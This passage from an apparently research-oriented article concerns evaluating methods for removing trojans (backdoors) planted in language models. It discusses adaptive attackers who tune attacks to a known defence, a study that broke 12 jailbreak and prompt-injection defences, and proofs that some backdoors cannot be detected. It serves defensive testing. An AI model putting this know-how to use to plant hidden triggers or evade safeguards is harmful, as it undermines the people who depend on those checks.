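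Any such substitute needs testing too. Researchers could take a model small enough to pre-train several times, plant the same trojans during pre-training and with the substitute, and see whether removal methods rank in the same order. Matching rankings in a small model would still leave some doubt about large ones. But if the rankings differed, testers would know not to rely on the substitute, and groups that can afford pre-training could share their trojaned models with those that can't.

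### Attackers who know the defence

All the designs so far fix the attacks before testing the defence, whereas a real attacker can read about the defence and plan around it. An attack designed this way is called adaptive. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers got past all 12, with a success rate above 90% for most, by tuning general search methods to each defence and using far more computing power.

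Someone who plants a trojan has to commit when they release the model or the poisoned data, whereas someone who writes a jailbreak can keep trying new prompts against a defence already in place. This gives a defender an advantage if they later use a method the trojan's author did not foresee. Published methods don't give that advantage, because an attacker can try them before releasing anything.

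A removal test can include an attacker who adapts to the removal method. The tester gives someone a fixed budget, tells them how the method works, and lets them choose the injection settings that best survive it, provided that the model still behaves normally without the trigger. The tester can then report the attack success rate for that budget beside the results from the fixed suite. The adaptive test is worth running only on methods that pass the fixed suite, since the others have already failed.

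Work on related attacks offers some useful rules for reporting. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests combinations of jailbreak defences against attackers who know the defence they face. It states openly that one defence was too expensive to test this way. It also presents its results as the outcome of a harder test, not as corrections to the original papers. It would be fair to make the same distinction when a removal method worked as claimed on one kind of trojan and later failed on another.

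*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol that specifies the defences, what the attacker knows, the measures, and how to interpret either outcome. One measure is how much useful work the system still does compared with an undefended one. A similar protocol for trojan removal might require a worst-case attack success rate below 5% and a loss of at most 2% on benchmarks. Setting these limits in advance would stop researchers from choosing whichever summary makes their method look best.

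Even an adaptive test covers only the attacks that someone has found. Reese and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse pattern in which adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb, and they call for defences with mathematical guarantees. One existing approach adds random noise during training, which someone who downloads a finished model does not control.

Theory also limits what any test can establish. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, an attacker can plant trojans in certain simple kinds of model so that no efficient test can detect them, even with full access to the weights. The proofs do not cover language models trained in the ordinary way, but they show that failing to find a trojan does not guarantee, in general, that a model has none. A defender can still sometimes remove a trojan without detecting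 it. Later theoretical work proves this for some restricted kinds of task, where the guarantee depends on the structure of the task and holds however the attacker built the model.
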